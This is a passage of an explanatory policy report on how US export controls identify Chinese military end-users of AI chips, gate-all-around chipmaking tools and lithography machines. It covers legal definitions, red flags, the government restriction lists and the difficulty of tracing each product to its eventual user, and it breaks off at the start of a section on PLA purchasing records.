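# Identifying military end-users of advanced chips and chipmaking tools sold to China

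## Who counts as a military end-user, and what a seller must know

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to hold back exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The bureau (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. The products that matter most here are tools for making gate-all-around transistors (used in the newest logic chips, with a control electrode that surrounds the channel on all sides), lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and AI chips, which train and run AI models. Many of the Chinese organisations that want these products are commercial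 firms, so BIS and the sellers have to work out which organisations are military end-users. These are, roughly, armed forces or organisations whose work supports military uses.

Suppose a cloud company in China buys several thousand AI chips for its data centre. It uses most of them for its own shopping and search services and rents out the rest by the hour. One customer is a university, where a laboratory uses the rented chips to model the flight of a hypersonic missile. Is the end-user the cloud company, the university or the laboratory?

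Export law requires three separate facts about this arrangement: who buys the chips, who uses them, and what they are used for. The cloud company is the buyer. The cloud company, the university and the laboratory are all users, each in a slightly different sense. They use the chips mostly for online shopping, but also for some missile design. *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls* (2020), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its military rules, describes the end use as how a product will ultimately be used, and the end-user as whoever will ultimately use it. The word "ultimately" creates a difficulty for the chip seller, because the invoice names the buyer, and the use that worries the government may begin two years after delivery.

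Chips also pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Toolmakers sell lithography machines and other equipment to fabs, the factories that make chips. A fab may make chips for many design firms at once. Other companies mount the chips on boards and build servers, which go, often through distributors, to data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out. To know whether a machine serves the Chinese armed forces, a toolmaker would have to trace the chips made with it through all these stages. A chip seller is closer to the user but must also account for rentals, which involve no shipment of goods.

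### The two definitions

The definitions are in section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. Military end use covers building an item into a military article, as well as using an item that "supports or contributes to" the article's development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing. A processor used to design a missile therefore counts, even if it is never installed in one. Military articles, for this purpose, are the weapons and defence goods on the US Munitions List, plus some less sensitive military goods on the Commerce Department's control list.

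Military end-users include the army, navy, air force, marines and coast guard, the national guard and national police, and government intelligence or reconnaissance organisations (military intelligence has a stricter section of its own). BIS also includes any person or organisation whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. Nearly all the difficulty comes from that clause, which sets no share of revenue or number of contracts above which a company counts. A shipyard that builds only destroyers clearly qualifies, but a seller has no numerical test for a software firm with one army contract among a thousand.

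In the cloud example, the missile modelling is a military end use because it supports the development of a weapon. The laboratory looks like a military end-user, but it is less clear whether that makes the whole university one. The cloud company is even harder to classify, because it rents to anyone and one could argue either way about whether its "functions" are "intended" to support the missile. The laboratory takes only a small part of the capacity, but this makes little difference because the licence requirement applies to an item intended "entirely or in part" for a military end use or end-user.

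These definitions used to be narrower. From 2007, the military rule for China covered only end uses, so it did not apply to goods sold to the Chinese navy for a non-military purpose. In 2020, BIS extended the rule to Chinese military end-users. It also broadened the meaning of "use", so that any one of the six activities from operation to refurbishing was enough, and included items that only support or contribute to military production. BIS added several categories of ordinary electronics and chipmaking equipment to the goods covered, and told licence officers to start from a presumption of denial. Exporters also had to start filing electronic records for nearly all shipments to China regardless of value, whereas many shipments under $2,500 had previously been exempt.

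In its 2020 rule, BIS said it was receiving about two or three licence applications a year for military end uses in China and for military end uses or end-users in Russia and Venezuela combined. It attributed the low number to applicants expecting a refusal, and it expected only a few more applications after the rule changed. Licence officers therefore see almost none of these transactions as declared military sales, and in most cases the seller's own judgement decides the matter before any official has heard of the deal.

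For China, section 744.21 requires a licence only for items listed in Supplement No. 2, whereas for Russia and Belarus it covers every item under US jurisdiction. The rule covers a Chinese military end-user outside China only if BIS has named it. Some exports, including those of the most advanced AI chips, already need a licence for another reason. For these, the military definitions matter when the application is reviewed, because the presumption of denial also applies if the items are going to a military end-user.

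In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed new controls on "military-support end users", a class separate from the armed forces themselves. Two years later, the contents of part 744 of the bureau's regulations, *Control Policy*, which covers users and uses, still listed no section under that name.

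### What it means to know

A seller breaks section 744.21 by exporting without a licence while having "knowledge" that the item is intended for a military end use or end-user. According to the law firm GW Thompson Law, which quotes the regulation, knowledge includes not only being sure or practically sure of a fact, but also "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts.

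The regulations don't specify how likely something must be to count as a "high probability". *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have replaced the phrase with "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%, and would have judged sellers by what a reasonable person would have known. "High probability" was still the standard in July 2025, when an exporter of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design chips, agreed to a $140 million resolution with the Justice Department and BIS over sales to China. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, points out that the BIS part of the settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, as well as on what it actually knew. He regards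 this as an escalation that BIS guidance in 2024 and early 2025 had foreshadowed.

The evidence that can establish such awareness is open to dispute. In a case against the company Unisol, BIS inferred knowledge from a warning another firm had sent about a camera sale. GW Thompson Law objects that BIS's charging letter does not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning.

In practice, the standard requires sellers to resolve "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an export is going to the wrong user, use or place. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the steps. A seller reviews the information it receives in the normal course of business. If nothing looks odd and no other rule requires a check, the seller may take the customer's word without checking it. If something does look odd, the seller must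 inquire and then reassess all the information in light of the answers. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. Proceeding anyway risks a finding that the seller had knowledge. An employee's knowledge can be attributed to the firm. A firm also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the product for.

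The guidance lists 29 red flags. The older ones describe clumsy smuggling: a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer turns down routine installation and training, a freight forwarder appears as the final destination. BIS wrote many of the later ones for the chip industry, and they are more specific:

- A fab that makes only older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
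- A distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment of a kind that the supplier normally customises for, or installs at, the user's site.
- A new customer shares senior managers or lead engineers with a company that BIS has already restricted.
- A bridge or tunnel joins the customer's building to one that makes advanced chips.
- A customer asks for servicing of a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work.

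All of these depend on something looking wrong, and in the cloud example nothing does. Cloud companies buy AI chips in bulk, have data centres to put them in, and pay in the normal way. A chip seller that has heard nothing about the university can rely on the buyer's statement that the use is commercial. If the laboratory signs up a year later, the seller still did not have knowledge "at the time of the export", which is when section 744.21 requires it. The red-flag system can catch a buyer that misrepresents itself, but it is much weaker against a genuine cloud company that also has a military customer.

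Another red flag would require a seller who knows that a restricted company owns part of a customer to find out the percentage, or to obtain a licence where one might be necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended this requirement in November 2025, along with the wider rule on affiliates that contains it, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Industry disputes how much screening sellers can reasonably do.

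### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and research between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015. The US Defense Department says the strategy lets the People's Liberation Army (PLA) acquire technology and expertise from companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities", a description reproduced in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. The Commerce Department tells exporters in the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* that the policy can make it difficult to identify Chinese counterparts with links to military end-users.

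These are an adversary's accounts of the policy. Beijing's desire for civilian firms to help the PLA makes it more likely that any given firm does, but doesn't prove it. Purchasing records are the place to check how close the ties are in practice. The policy does make a civilian label less informative, because a seller can learn more from the line of business on a customer's website in a country where arms makers are a separate industry.

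### Three lists

The US government keeps several lists that name some of the companies it has concluded are a problem. News reports often call them all "blacklists", but their legal effects have little in common.

| List | Who keeps it | Ground for listing | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | BIS, through a committee of several departments | Activity, or a significant risk of activity, against US national security or foreign policy | Exporters need a licence, often for every item under US jurisdiction, and BIS usually refuses it |
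| Military End-User List | BIS, through the same committee | The committee has found the company to be a military end-user | Exporters need a licence for the Supplement No. 2 goods, with a presumption of denial |
| Pentagon list (Section 1260H) | Defense Department, yearly | The department has found it to be a "Chinese military company" operating in the United States | No export ban; limits on Pentagon contracts |

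The Entity List is the most severe of the three for a chip buyer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a company without showing that it meets the definition of a military end-user. The reasons are often military, though. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) includes some companies that the agency accused of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation, with ties to hypersonic weapons development and to software for modelling weapons damage. The licence requirement for those companies covers all items.

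BIS states that the Military End-User List is not exhaustive for companies inside China, so a seller who finds no match must still decide whether the customer fits the definition of a military end-user. A listed company can ask to be removed, but it must explain why it doesn't fit that definition.

Congress requires the Pentagon list under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act. The June 2026 update added 65 entities and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Cross's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* puts the new total at 188. The list includes the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, according to Taipei Times' *Alibaba, Baidu help Chinese military, Pentagon says* (2026). Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label, as Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist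 raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*.

An American company may still deal with a firm on the Pentagon list. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* contrasts this list with the Entity List, which restricts exports, and with two Treasury lists, one that freezes assets and one that restricts investment. For years a Pentagon listing mainly harmed a firm's reputation. Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a further contracting ban starts on 30 June 2027, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026).

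The Pentagon's test also differs from the one in export law. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains that a company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" under criteria that include affiliation with China's industry ministry, its defence-science agency or the PLA. The National Law Review adds location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone and possession of a military production licence. Most of these criteria concern affiliation or address, and none requires that a particular product went into a weapon or helped to make one. So a Pentagon listing does not make Alibaba a military end-user in export law, though a chip seller who had read the list would probably find it harder to deny awareness of the risk.

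The list also reflects more than findings of fact. The department announced a version on 13 February 2026 that omitted the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT, two of China's most important chip companies, and then withdrew it. DLA Piper (2026) found that the June version was almost identical but kept both companies on the list. Their relations with the PLA seem unlikely to have changed that much in four months.

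### Controls on products, countries, users and uses

A government can restrict sales to listed companies, or it can control the product, the country it goes to, or its use. US rules combine all four types of control, and what a seller has to find out depends on the type.

Export controls can depend on the product, the country, the user or the use, and they get harder to verify in roughly that order. A product control depends on technical properties, such as a chip's processing power, which the seller knows best. A country control depends on where the product is going or where the buyer is headquartered, which the seller can usually learn unless the product is smuggled. A user control requires knowing the buyer's real identity and connections. A use control requires knowing what happens on someone else's premises after the sale, possibly years later. The difficulty of verifying users and uses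 is much of the case for country-wide bans.

The military end-user rule controls both users and uses, but only for certain products and countries. Another use control, Section 744.23 of the regulations, restricts equipment for fabs that make advanced chips, regardless of who ends up with the chips. BIS imposed it for military reasons but wrote it so that nobody has to prove a military connection. The test is which chips the fab makes, and engineers can at least investigate what a production line is capable of.

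The newest rule makes the same substitution and applies directly to the cloud case. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import advanced AI chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. A red flag in the "Know Your Customer" guidance addressed this, but it depended on a control category for trained AI model weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abolished in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, deals with the renting itself. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to entities with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also adds a control based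 on the destination country alone, requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are going to a company with an American parent. The reason is the risk of diversion (the passing of goods to a user or use other than the declared one).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes its use after the original export, so a lawful sale no longer permanently protects the laboratory's arrangement. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, at one data centre or across several linked ones. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips.

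BIS justifies the rule on the grounds that such computing could help with weapons design and cyber-espionage, but whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved. A data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese drug company looking for new antibiotics. This control would not apply if the data centre rented 500 to a Chinese missile laboratory and had no other Chinese customers.

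## What the three products reveal about their eventual users

A seller can measure what a machine or a chip does before shipping it, but those measurements are a poor guide to whether the user will be military. Most of the companies between a chipmaking tool and a weapon have plenty of civilian customers. Fewer firms come between an AI chip and a military laboratory, because the chip is ready to use when it leaves the factory. But owners can easily resell it, and people can use it over a network without owning it.

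### Gate-all-around tools

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current runs through a strip of silicon, the channel, and the voltage on a neighbouring electrode, the gate, turns the current on or off. As manufacturers made transistors smaller, the gate had less control over the channel, and current leaked through switches that should have been off. Engineers responded by changing the transistor's shape (IEEE Spectrum, 2019). For decades they had mostly built transistors flat, with the gate on top of the channel. They then raised the channel into a thin upright fin, which the gate covers on three sides (the FinFET). In a gate-all-around (GAA) transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

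The usual GAA transistor has several flat channels, or nanosheets, one above another. Together they carry more current than a fin that takes up the same area, according to imec's *Entering nanosheet transistor era*. imec is a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing processes for the chip industry. In early 2022 it expected Samsung, Intel and TSMC, among others, to move gradually to nanosheets for the generations of logic chips known as 3 nm and 2 nm. (These names used to refer to a measurement on the chip. Now they are only labels, and a smaller number means a newer and denser chip.)

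Armed forces want these chips for much the same reasons as everyone else, because they are faster and use less power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) adds that they should tolerate radiation better, which commercial satellites need as well as military ones.

A fab makes nanosheets in roughly the following order, which *A Review of the Gate-All-Around Nanosheet FET Process Opportunities* sets out in more detail:

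1. It grows alternating layers of silicon-germanium and silicon on a wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips. The silicon layers will become the channels. The silicon-germanium holds them apart for the time being.
2. It cuts the layers into narrow ridges, insulates each ridge from its neighbours and lays a temporary gate across them.
3. It etches the edges of the silicon-germanium back a little, sideways, and fills the gaps with insulator, so that the finished gate will not touch the two ends of the transistor. imec considers this the most complex part of the process. The fab then grows the ends, where current enters and leaves.
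4. It removes the temporary gate and etches away the rest of the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets suspended with empty space around them.
5. It coats the sheets on all sides, including underneath, with insulator and then with metal. The insulator goes on by atomic-layer deposition, which builds up a film by less than one layer of atoms at a time.

Much of this is old technology. Once the layers are in place, the next few steps are the same as for an ordinary FinFET, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Stacked Nanosheets and Forksheet FETs*. Memory-chip makers also use atomic-layer deposition, and *Construction of a FinFET* explains that fins need it too, because other methods coat their tall sides unevenly. Fabs have long grown silicon-germanium at the ends of ordinary transistors, but GAA is unusual in requiring them to remove it sideways from between layers of silicon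 without damaging the silicon.

US rules use that step to define a GAA tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) controls etching equipment that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon (a "silicon germanium-to-silicon etch selectivity" of at least 100:1), measured on material that contains at least 30% germanium.

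To see why the ratio matters, suppose the silicon sheets are 5 nm thick and 30 nm wide, so the etch has to cut 15 nm inwards from each side to clear the space between them. At a ratio of 10:1, the silicon near the edges would lose about 1.5 nm from both its upper and lower faces, or more than half its thickness in total. At 100:1, it would lose about 0.3 nm in total.

The limit covers both dry etching, which uses reactive gases, and wet etching, which uses liquid chemicals. In September 2024, BIS extended the licence requirement for dry-etching equipment to the whole world, with an exception for countries that have equivalent controls. The 2023 rule also covers machines that grow the layers if they have several chambers, keep the wafer in a high vacuum or inert gas between steps, clean it in a dedicated chamber and deposit the material at 685 °C or below.

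Such definitions are hard to write without catching older tools. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled equipment "capable of" certain deposition steps. One commenter replied that fabs had used such equipment for more than two decades to deposit tungsten on chips of the 90 nm generation and older. Another entry, for a tool that deposits cobalt, turned out to include machines widely used for 65 nm chips. BIS dropped the cobalt entry and in several others replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar wording. Toolmakers can apply a design-based definition more easily, but a fab may run a tool in ways its maker did not intend.

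The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the equipment it added in 2023 is, "with limited exceptions", useful only for making logic chips that have non-planar transistors or are of the 16/14 nm generation or newer. Non-planar transistors include both FinFETs and gate-all-around (GAA) transistors. Anyone who finds one of these tools in a fab can therefore infer that its operator makes advanced chips, or hopes to, but can't always infer that the chips are GAA. BIS acknowledges that one kind of vertical etching is critical for GAA and also important for making fins. The advanced chips may be for phones and laptops.

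Two further controls cover knowledge and software. The 2024 rule requires a licence for technology used to develop or produce GAA chips, including "process recipes", the settings for a manufacturing step. Recipes matter because a fab may already own general-purpose tools that could do part of the work. The rule excludes chip layouts and design software. It also excludes a common type of flash memory that uses vertical GAA transistors. Without that exclusion, a control aimed at the newest processors would also have covered technology for ordinary data storage.

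Design software had come under control two years earlier. Engineers describe how signals should move through a circuit, and software turns the description into logic and then into a physical layout, from which a fab makes its printing masks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) controls software "specially designed" for GAA chips if it carries a design through to a layout, or if it optimises the chip's power use or timing. BIS admitted that it can be difficult to tell whether a program meets this test, because suppliers sell the software in modules and distinguish products by their capabilities, which may be proprietary, rather than by the type of chip. It asked the public which features were particularly suited to GAA design.

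Design software can also reach a military user directly, because the buyer may be the user, as when a design-tool company sold to a Chinese military university. Manufacturing tools reach military users much less directly.

None of these thresholds refers to a user. Suppose a toolmaker sells two identical etching machines, one to a fab that makes phone processors and the other to a fab that makes radar processors. Both have a selectivity of 100:1, need the same gases and wear out the same parts, so an engineer who took them apart could not tell which fab each came from.

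The toolmaker may not even be able to tell what kind of chip its customer makes. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes between equipment that only advanced chips need and "node-agnostic" equipment that serves old and new chips alike. BIS restricts the first kind for China as a whole but the second only for certain users and uses, so the seller of node-agnostic tools has to find out what the fab is doing. CSIS quotes an allegation by analysts at the firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had bought tools for 28 nm production and used them for 7 nm. The claim was plausible because most of the tools suit both generations. CSIS thinks the government gave it some credence, since BIS added eight red flags for sellers in December 2024.

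If a toolmaker can mistake a 7 nm fab for a 28 nm one, it has little chance of identifying the customers of the fab's customers. Companies that supply parts and materials are even further removed, and one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that many layers of purchasing might lie between such a supplier and the fab. BIS replied that the rule might be a challenge for some exporters but was important for national security. Asked whether a signed statement from the customer would be enough, BIS said that obtaining one was good practice but not enough by itself.

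Some GAA tools also reach their buyer before the chips have any users. In December 2024, CSIS described SMIC as struggling to mass-produce 7 nm chips and to move on to 5 nm, whereas leading manufacturers planned to adopt GAA at 3 nm or 2 nm. A fab in SMIC's position would first use a GAA tool for development, so it would have no GAA chips to sell, and no customers for them, when the toolmaker had to decide whether to ship.

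### Lithography machines

A lithography machine works somewhat like a photographic enlarger in reverse. The fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and the machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses project a reduced image of the pattern onto a small area of the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure until it covers the whole surface. After a chemical bath develops the pattern, other machines etch it into the wafer or deposit new material. The wafer then returns to the lithography machine for the next layer, and an advanced chip needs dozens of these passes.

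Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the most capable type use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength, about 13.5 nm, and print finer patterns. The October 2023 rule gives a formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a machine using 193 nm light cannot print features smaller than about 48 nm. Immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and reduces the smallest feature to about 36 nm. The rule applies to 193 nm machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, so this part of the test separates immersion machines from dry ones.

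A fab can get around the optical limit with multipatterning, which can mean exposing the same layer more than once. Suppose a chip needs parallel lines 40 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, but the machine can print them no closer than 80 nm. The fab prints every second line and etches those lines into a protective film. It then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines. If the second set lands 3 nm off target, the spacing will alternate between 43 and 37 nm, and the circuit may fail. Other forms of multipatterning replace some of the exposures with extra deposition and etching.

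The rule includes a second measurement, dedicated chuck overlay, because of multipatterning. It measures how accurately a machine can align a new pattern with one it printed earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 2.4 nm. For machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, it claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment with any American content, with one exception. US rules normally apply only when American content reaches 25% of a product's value. This matters because the main supplier, ASML, is Dutch. Government sources told CSIS that under the December 2024 rules, the restrictions would begin with ASML's Twinscan NXT 2000i, so they would not cover some immersion machines.

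These measurements are a reasonable guide to what a fab could make. SMIC had no EUV machines, and CSIS regards multipatterning with DUV as critical to SMIC's 7 nm production, which included AI chips for Huawei and the main processor of a Huawei smartphone. Both products were made with the same class of machine and the same process generation, so no one could have determined from the overlay figure which of them a given machine was printing.

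One machine can serve all of a fab's customers because the fab changes the product by changing the masks. An operator loads the masks for a phone processor and runs a batch of wafers, then loads the masks for a car maker's chip and runs another batch without modifying the machine. A contract manufacturer may do this for hundreds of designs.

A rough calculation shows how little of a machine's time a military order might need. All of the following figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to check:

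- The machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs for 7,000 hours a year.
- Each wafer needs 40 exposures on machines of this type.
- Each wafer has room for 600 chips, of which half work.
- The armed forces want 60,000 chips a year for missile guidance.

The machine makes 1.4 million exposures a year, enough for 35,000 finished wafers. The military order of 200 wafers needs 8,000 exposures, which take 40 hours and are about 0.6% of the machine's annual exposures.

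A fab has more than one machine, so the military order is a smaller share of its total output. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month. A fab that makes 20,000 a month would need about seven of these machines and would produce 240,000 wafers a year, of which the military order would account for 0.08%.

Total output would not reveal such an order. If the proportion of working chips rose from 50% to 51%, the fab would produce 2% more working chips, an increase about 24 times the size of the military order. Yields can easily vary by that much for ordinary technical reasons.

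The answer depends most on the size of the chip and of the order. AI processors are much larger than guidance chips, so suppose a wafer holds only 20 working processors and the armed forces want 50,000. That order would take 2,500 wafers, about 1% of the fab's output, and 500 hours of machine time, about 7% of one machine's year. The fab's managers would surely know about such a significant order, but a toolmaker that could see only the machine's running hours would still notice nothing odd.

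Even so small a share could do harm. In the first case, 60,000 chips could guide 60,000 missiles. A fab that makes 60,000 military chips a year would look almost identical from outside to one that makes none, so the absence of visible signs is weak evidence that a fab makes no military chips.

Finding the order would require the fab's records, which show who commissioned each set of masks and how many wafers the fab delivered. These would be enough if a weapons institute commissioned the chip under its own name, but the customer may be a design firm that sells to an arms maker, or a front company. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, mass-produced AI chips for Huawei's shell companies, according to CSIS.

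The fab's records would also fail to identify the military user if the weapon contains a standard part. Many processors and memory chips are catalogue products that distributors sell to thousands of buyers. Such a chip has no military customer when the fab makes it. It acquires a military use when an arms maker solders it onto a board, perhaps a year later, and neither the fab nor the maker of the lithography machine has any reason to hear about it. Sales records can show which fabs bought lithography machines, but not which of these chips end up in weapons.

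A fab could also pass on the equipment itself. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that some Chinese fabs may resell tools, or an entire production line, to a maker of military products, and doubted that the US government could control what happened after shipment. BIS's summary of the comment names no specific case. BIS accepted that transfers within China were a concern but pointed out that such transfers already need a licence, that toolmakers usually have staff on site to help run the equipment, and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate. These safeguards are more reassuring for lithography machines than for smaller tools, because a lithography machine fills a room and needs expert installation, so its maker has a good chance of noticing if it moves. The maker's staff are much less likely to notice if the fab keeps the machine and starts using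 it with a new customer's mask.

### AI chips

An AI chip carries out a huge number of multiplications and additions at the same time. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, consists mainly of such operations on large tables of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network does its job well. A network that detects tumours in medical scans and one that detects warships in satellite images can have the same structure and run the same sequence of instructions on the chip, with only the numbers differing.

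The Bureau of Industry and Security lists military uses of AI that include planning, logistics, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Each closely resembles civilian work. Delivery companies plan routes and manage stock, weather services process radar images, and phone networks separate signals from noise. A chip that was bad at the military tasks would probably be bad at the civilian ones too, so it would be hard to build a chip that was useful only to civilians.

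The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore restricts AI chips that exceed specified performance thresholds (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Its main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the figure of roughly 15,800 used in the rule on rented computing. The measure separates fast chips from slow ones, but it can't separate military users from civilian ones, because a drug company and a missile laboratory may both need a fast chip.

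Chips below the threshold can also be sold legally in large numbers. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits and at one point expected to sell more than a million of them in China in 2024, according to CSIS. A military laboratory that wanted 1,000 would have needed fewer than one in a thousand of them. CSIS cites Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, who argues that the H20 was much poorer value than the H200 for training the most advanced models, but not for running them once trained. A military user that already had a model could therefore have made good use of a chip that met the limits.

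An advanced chip has a shorter path to its eventual user than a chipmaking tool does. A military laboratory with its own data centre could be only two or three sales away from the chip's designer, and it would not need a fab. Because the chips usually travel inside servers, the Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled both the chips and computers that contain them since October 2022.

But an AI chip is much easier to pass on than a lithography machine. It costs tens of thousands of dollars, fits in hand luggage and works in any suitable server. A new owner does not need the manufacturer to install it, and a used chip performs the same calculations as a new one. CSIS notes that every known smuggling method begins after the chip company has made the sale. By then the company has received the full price, so its only financial reason to investigate further is the risk of a fine. CSIS also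 cites reporting by the technology publication The Information on at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each involved in transactions worth more than $100 million.

Sales figures are only a rough guide to where the chips go. Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore rose from less than $1 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024. CSIS suggests this could be evidence of smuggling, since Singapore may not have enough spare electricity to run so many chips. That is a good reason to doubt that all the chips were operating in Singapore, but it does not show where they were instead, because a company can place an order in one country for a data centre in another. Even if investigators traced a batch to China, they would still have to find out whether the new owner was a military laboratory or an internet company.

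BIS has tried to shorten the chain for one important component, high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI processor with data quickly enough to keep it working. CSIS quotes an estimate that this memory accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. The December 2024 rules stopped sales of newer versions to China but allowed an older version if the supplier sold it to the end-user without a distributor and the buyer did not use it for AI or put it in AI chips. Selling directly removes one place where the supplier can lose track of the product, but the supplier still depends on the buyer to keep its promise about use.

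Remote use requires no shipment. When the university laboratory in the cloud example rents computing, it receives an account and a password. The chips stay in the same racks and belong to the same company, so there is no second invoice or customs form that might attract attention. The laboratory can use a thousand chips for three weeks and then close its account. If the next customer uses them to recommend films, the same chips could have a military user in March but not in April.

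The cloud company has records of who opened the account, who paid and how many chips the customer used, and it may be able to monitor more. These records identify a military user only if the account holder is the actual user. A software firm could rent the chips to do contract work for an army institute, or rent out its unused time to someone else. The cloud company would then know its customer but not necessarily the end user, much like a fab whose customer is a design firm.

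A trained AI model can also run on different hardware from the chips that trained it. Training produces a file of numbers, which the laboratory can copy to another computer in seconds. A drone may later run a reduced version of the model on a small, cheap processor that no export rule restricts. Investigators who recovered the drone would find that processor but no physical trace of the AI chips used in training. Chips made with a lithography machine, by contrast, end up inside the weapon, where someone can examine them.

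### Comparing the three routes

The products therefore call for different kinds of observation. An inspector can confirm that a lithography machine is still in the right building, and engineers can judge from a fab's equipment which generation of chips it could make. To link either fact to the armed forces, they would have to trace the chips through other companies' accounts. An AI chip leaves fewer companies to trace, but someone would have to know who was using it at a given time and why.

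| Product | Direct buyer | Usual steps to a military user | What someone would have to observe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAA tools and design software | A fab or research line for the tools; a chip designer for the software | Tools: fab, chip designer, board maker, arms maker, armed forces. Software: sometimes a direct sale to a military laboratory | Which chips the fab makes with the tools, who ordered them and what equipment they go into; for software, who runs it and what they design |
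| Lithography machine | A fab | Fab, chip designer, often a distributor, board maker, arms maker, armed forces | Whose masks the fab uses and how many wafers it delivers, then the designer's and distributor's sales, then the chips in military equipment |
| AI chip | A server maker, distributor or cloud company | Server maker, data centre, military user; resale or rental can add further steps | Where the chip is, who is using it at the time, what the work is for and where the resulting model goes |

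## What Chinese military purchasing records show

A chip seller can seldom trace its chips past the first few buyers, but the Chinese armed forces publish some of their purchases. A unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that wants a server posts a tender, a public request for bids that describes what it needs. Suppliers bid, and the unit then posts an award notice with the winner's name and usually the price. Researchers who collect these notices can start from a known military buyer and work back towards the seller, which is much easier than guessing which of a seller's many customers has a military client.

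### The 2022 chip study

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, was early to use this method. Its paper *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) searched more narrowly for AI chips. It covered 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 chips. The count included graphics processors of the kind Nvidia makes, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, and chips designed for one type of task, as long as they were useful for training AI systems.

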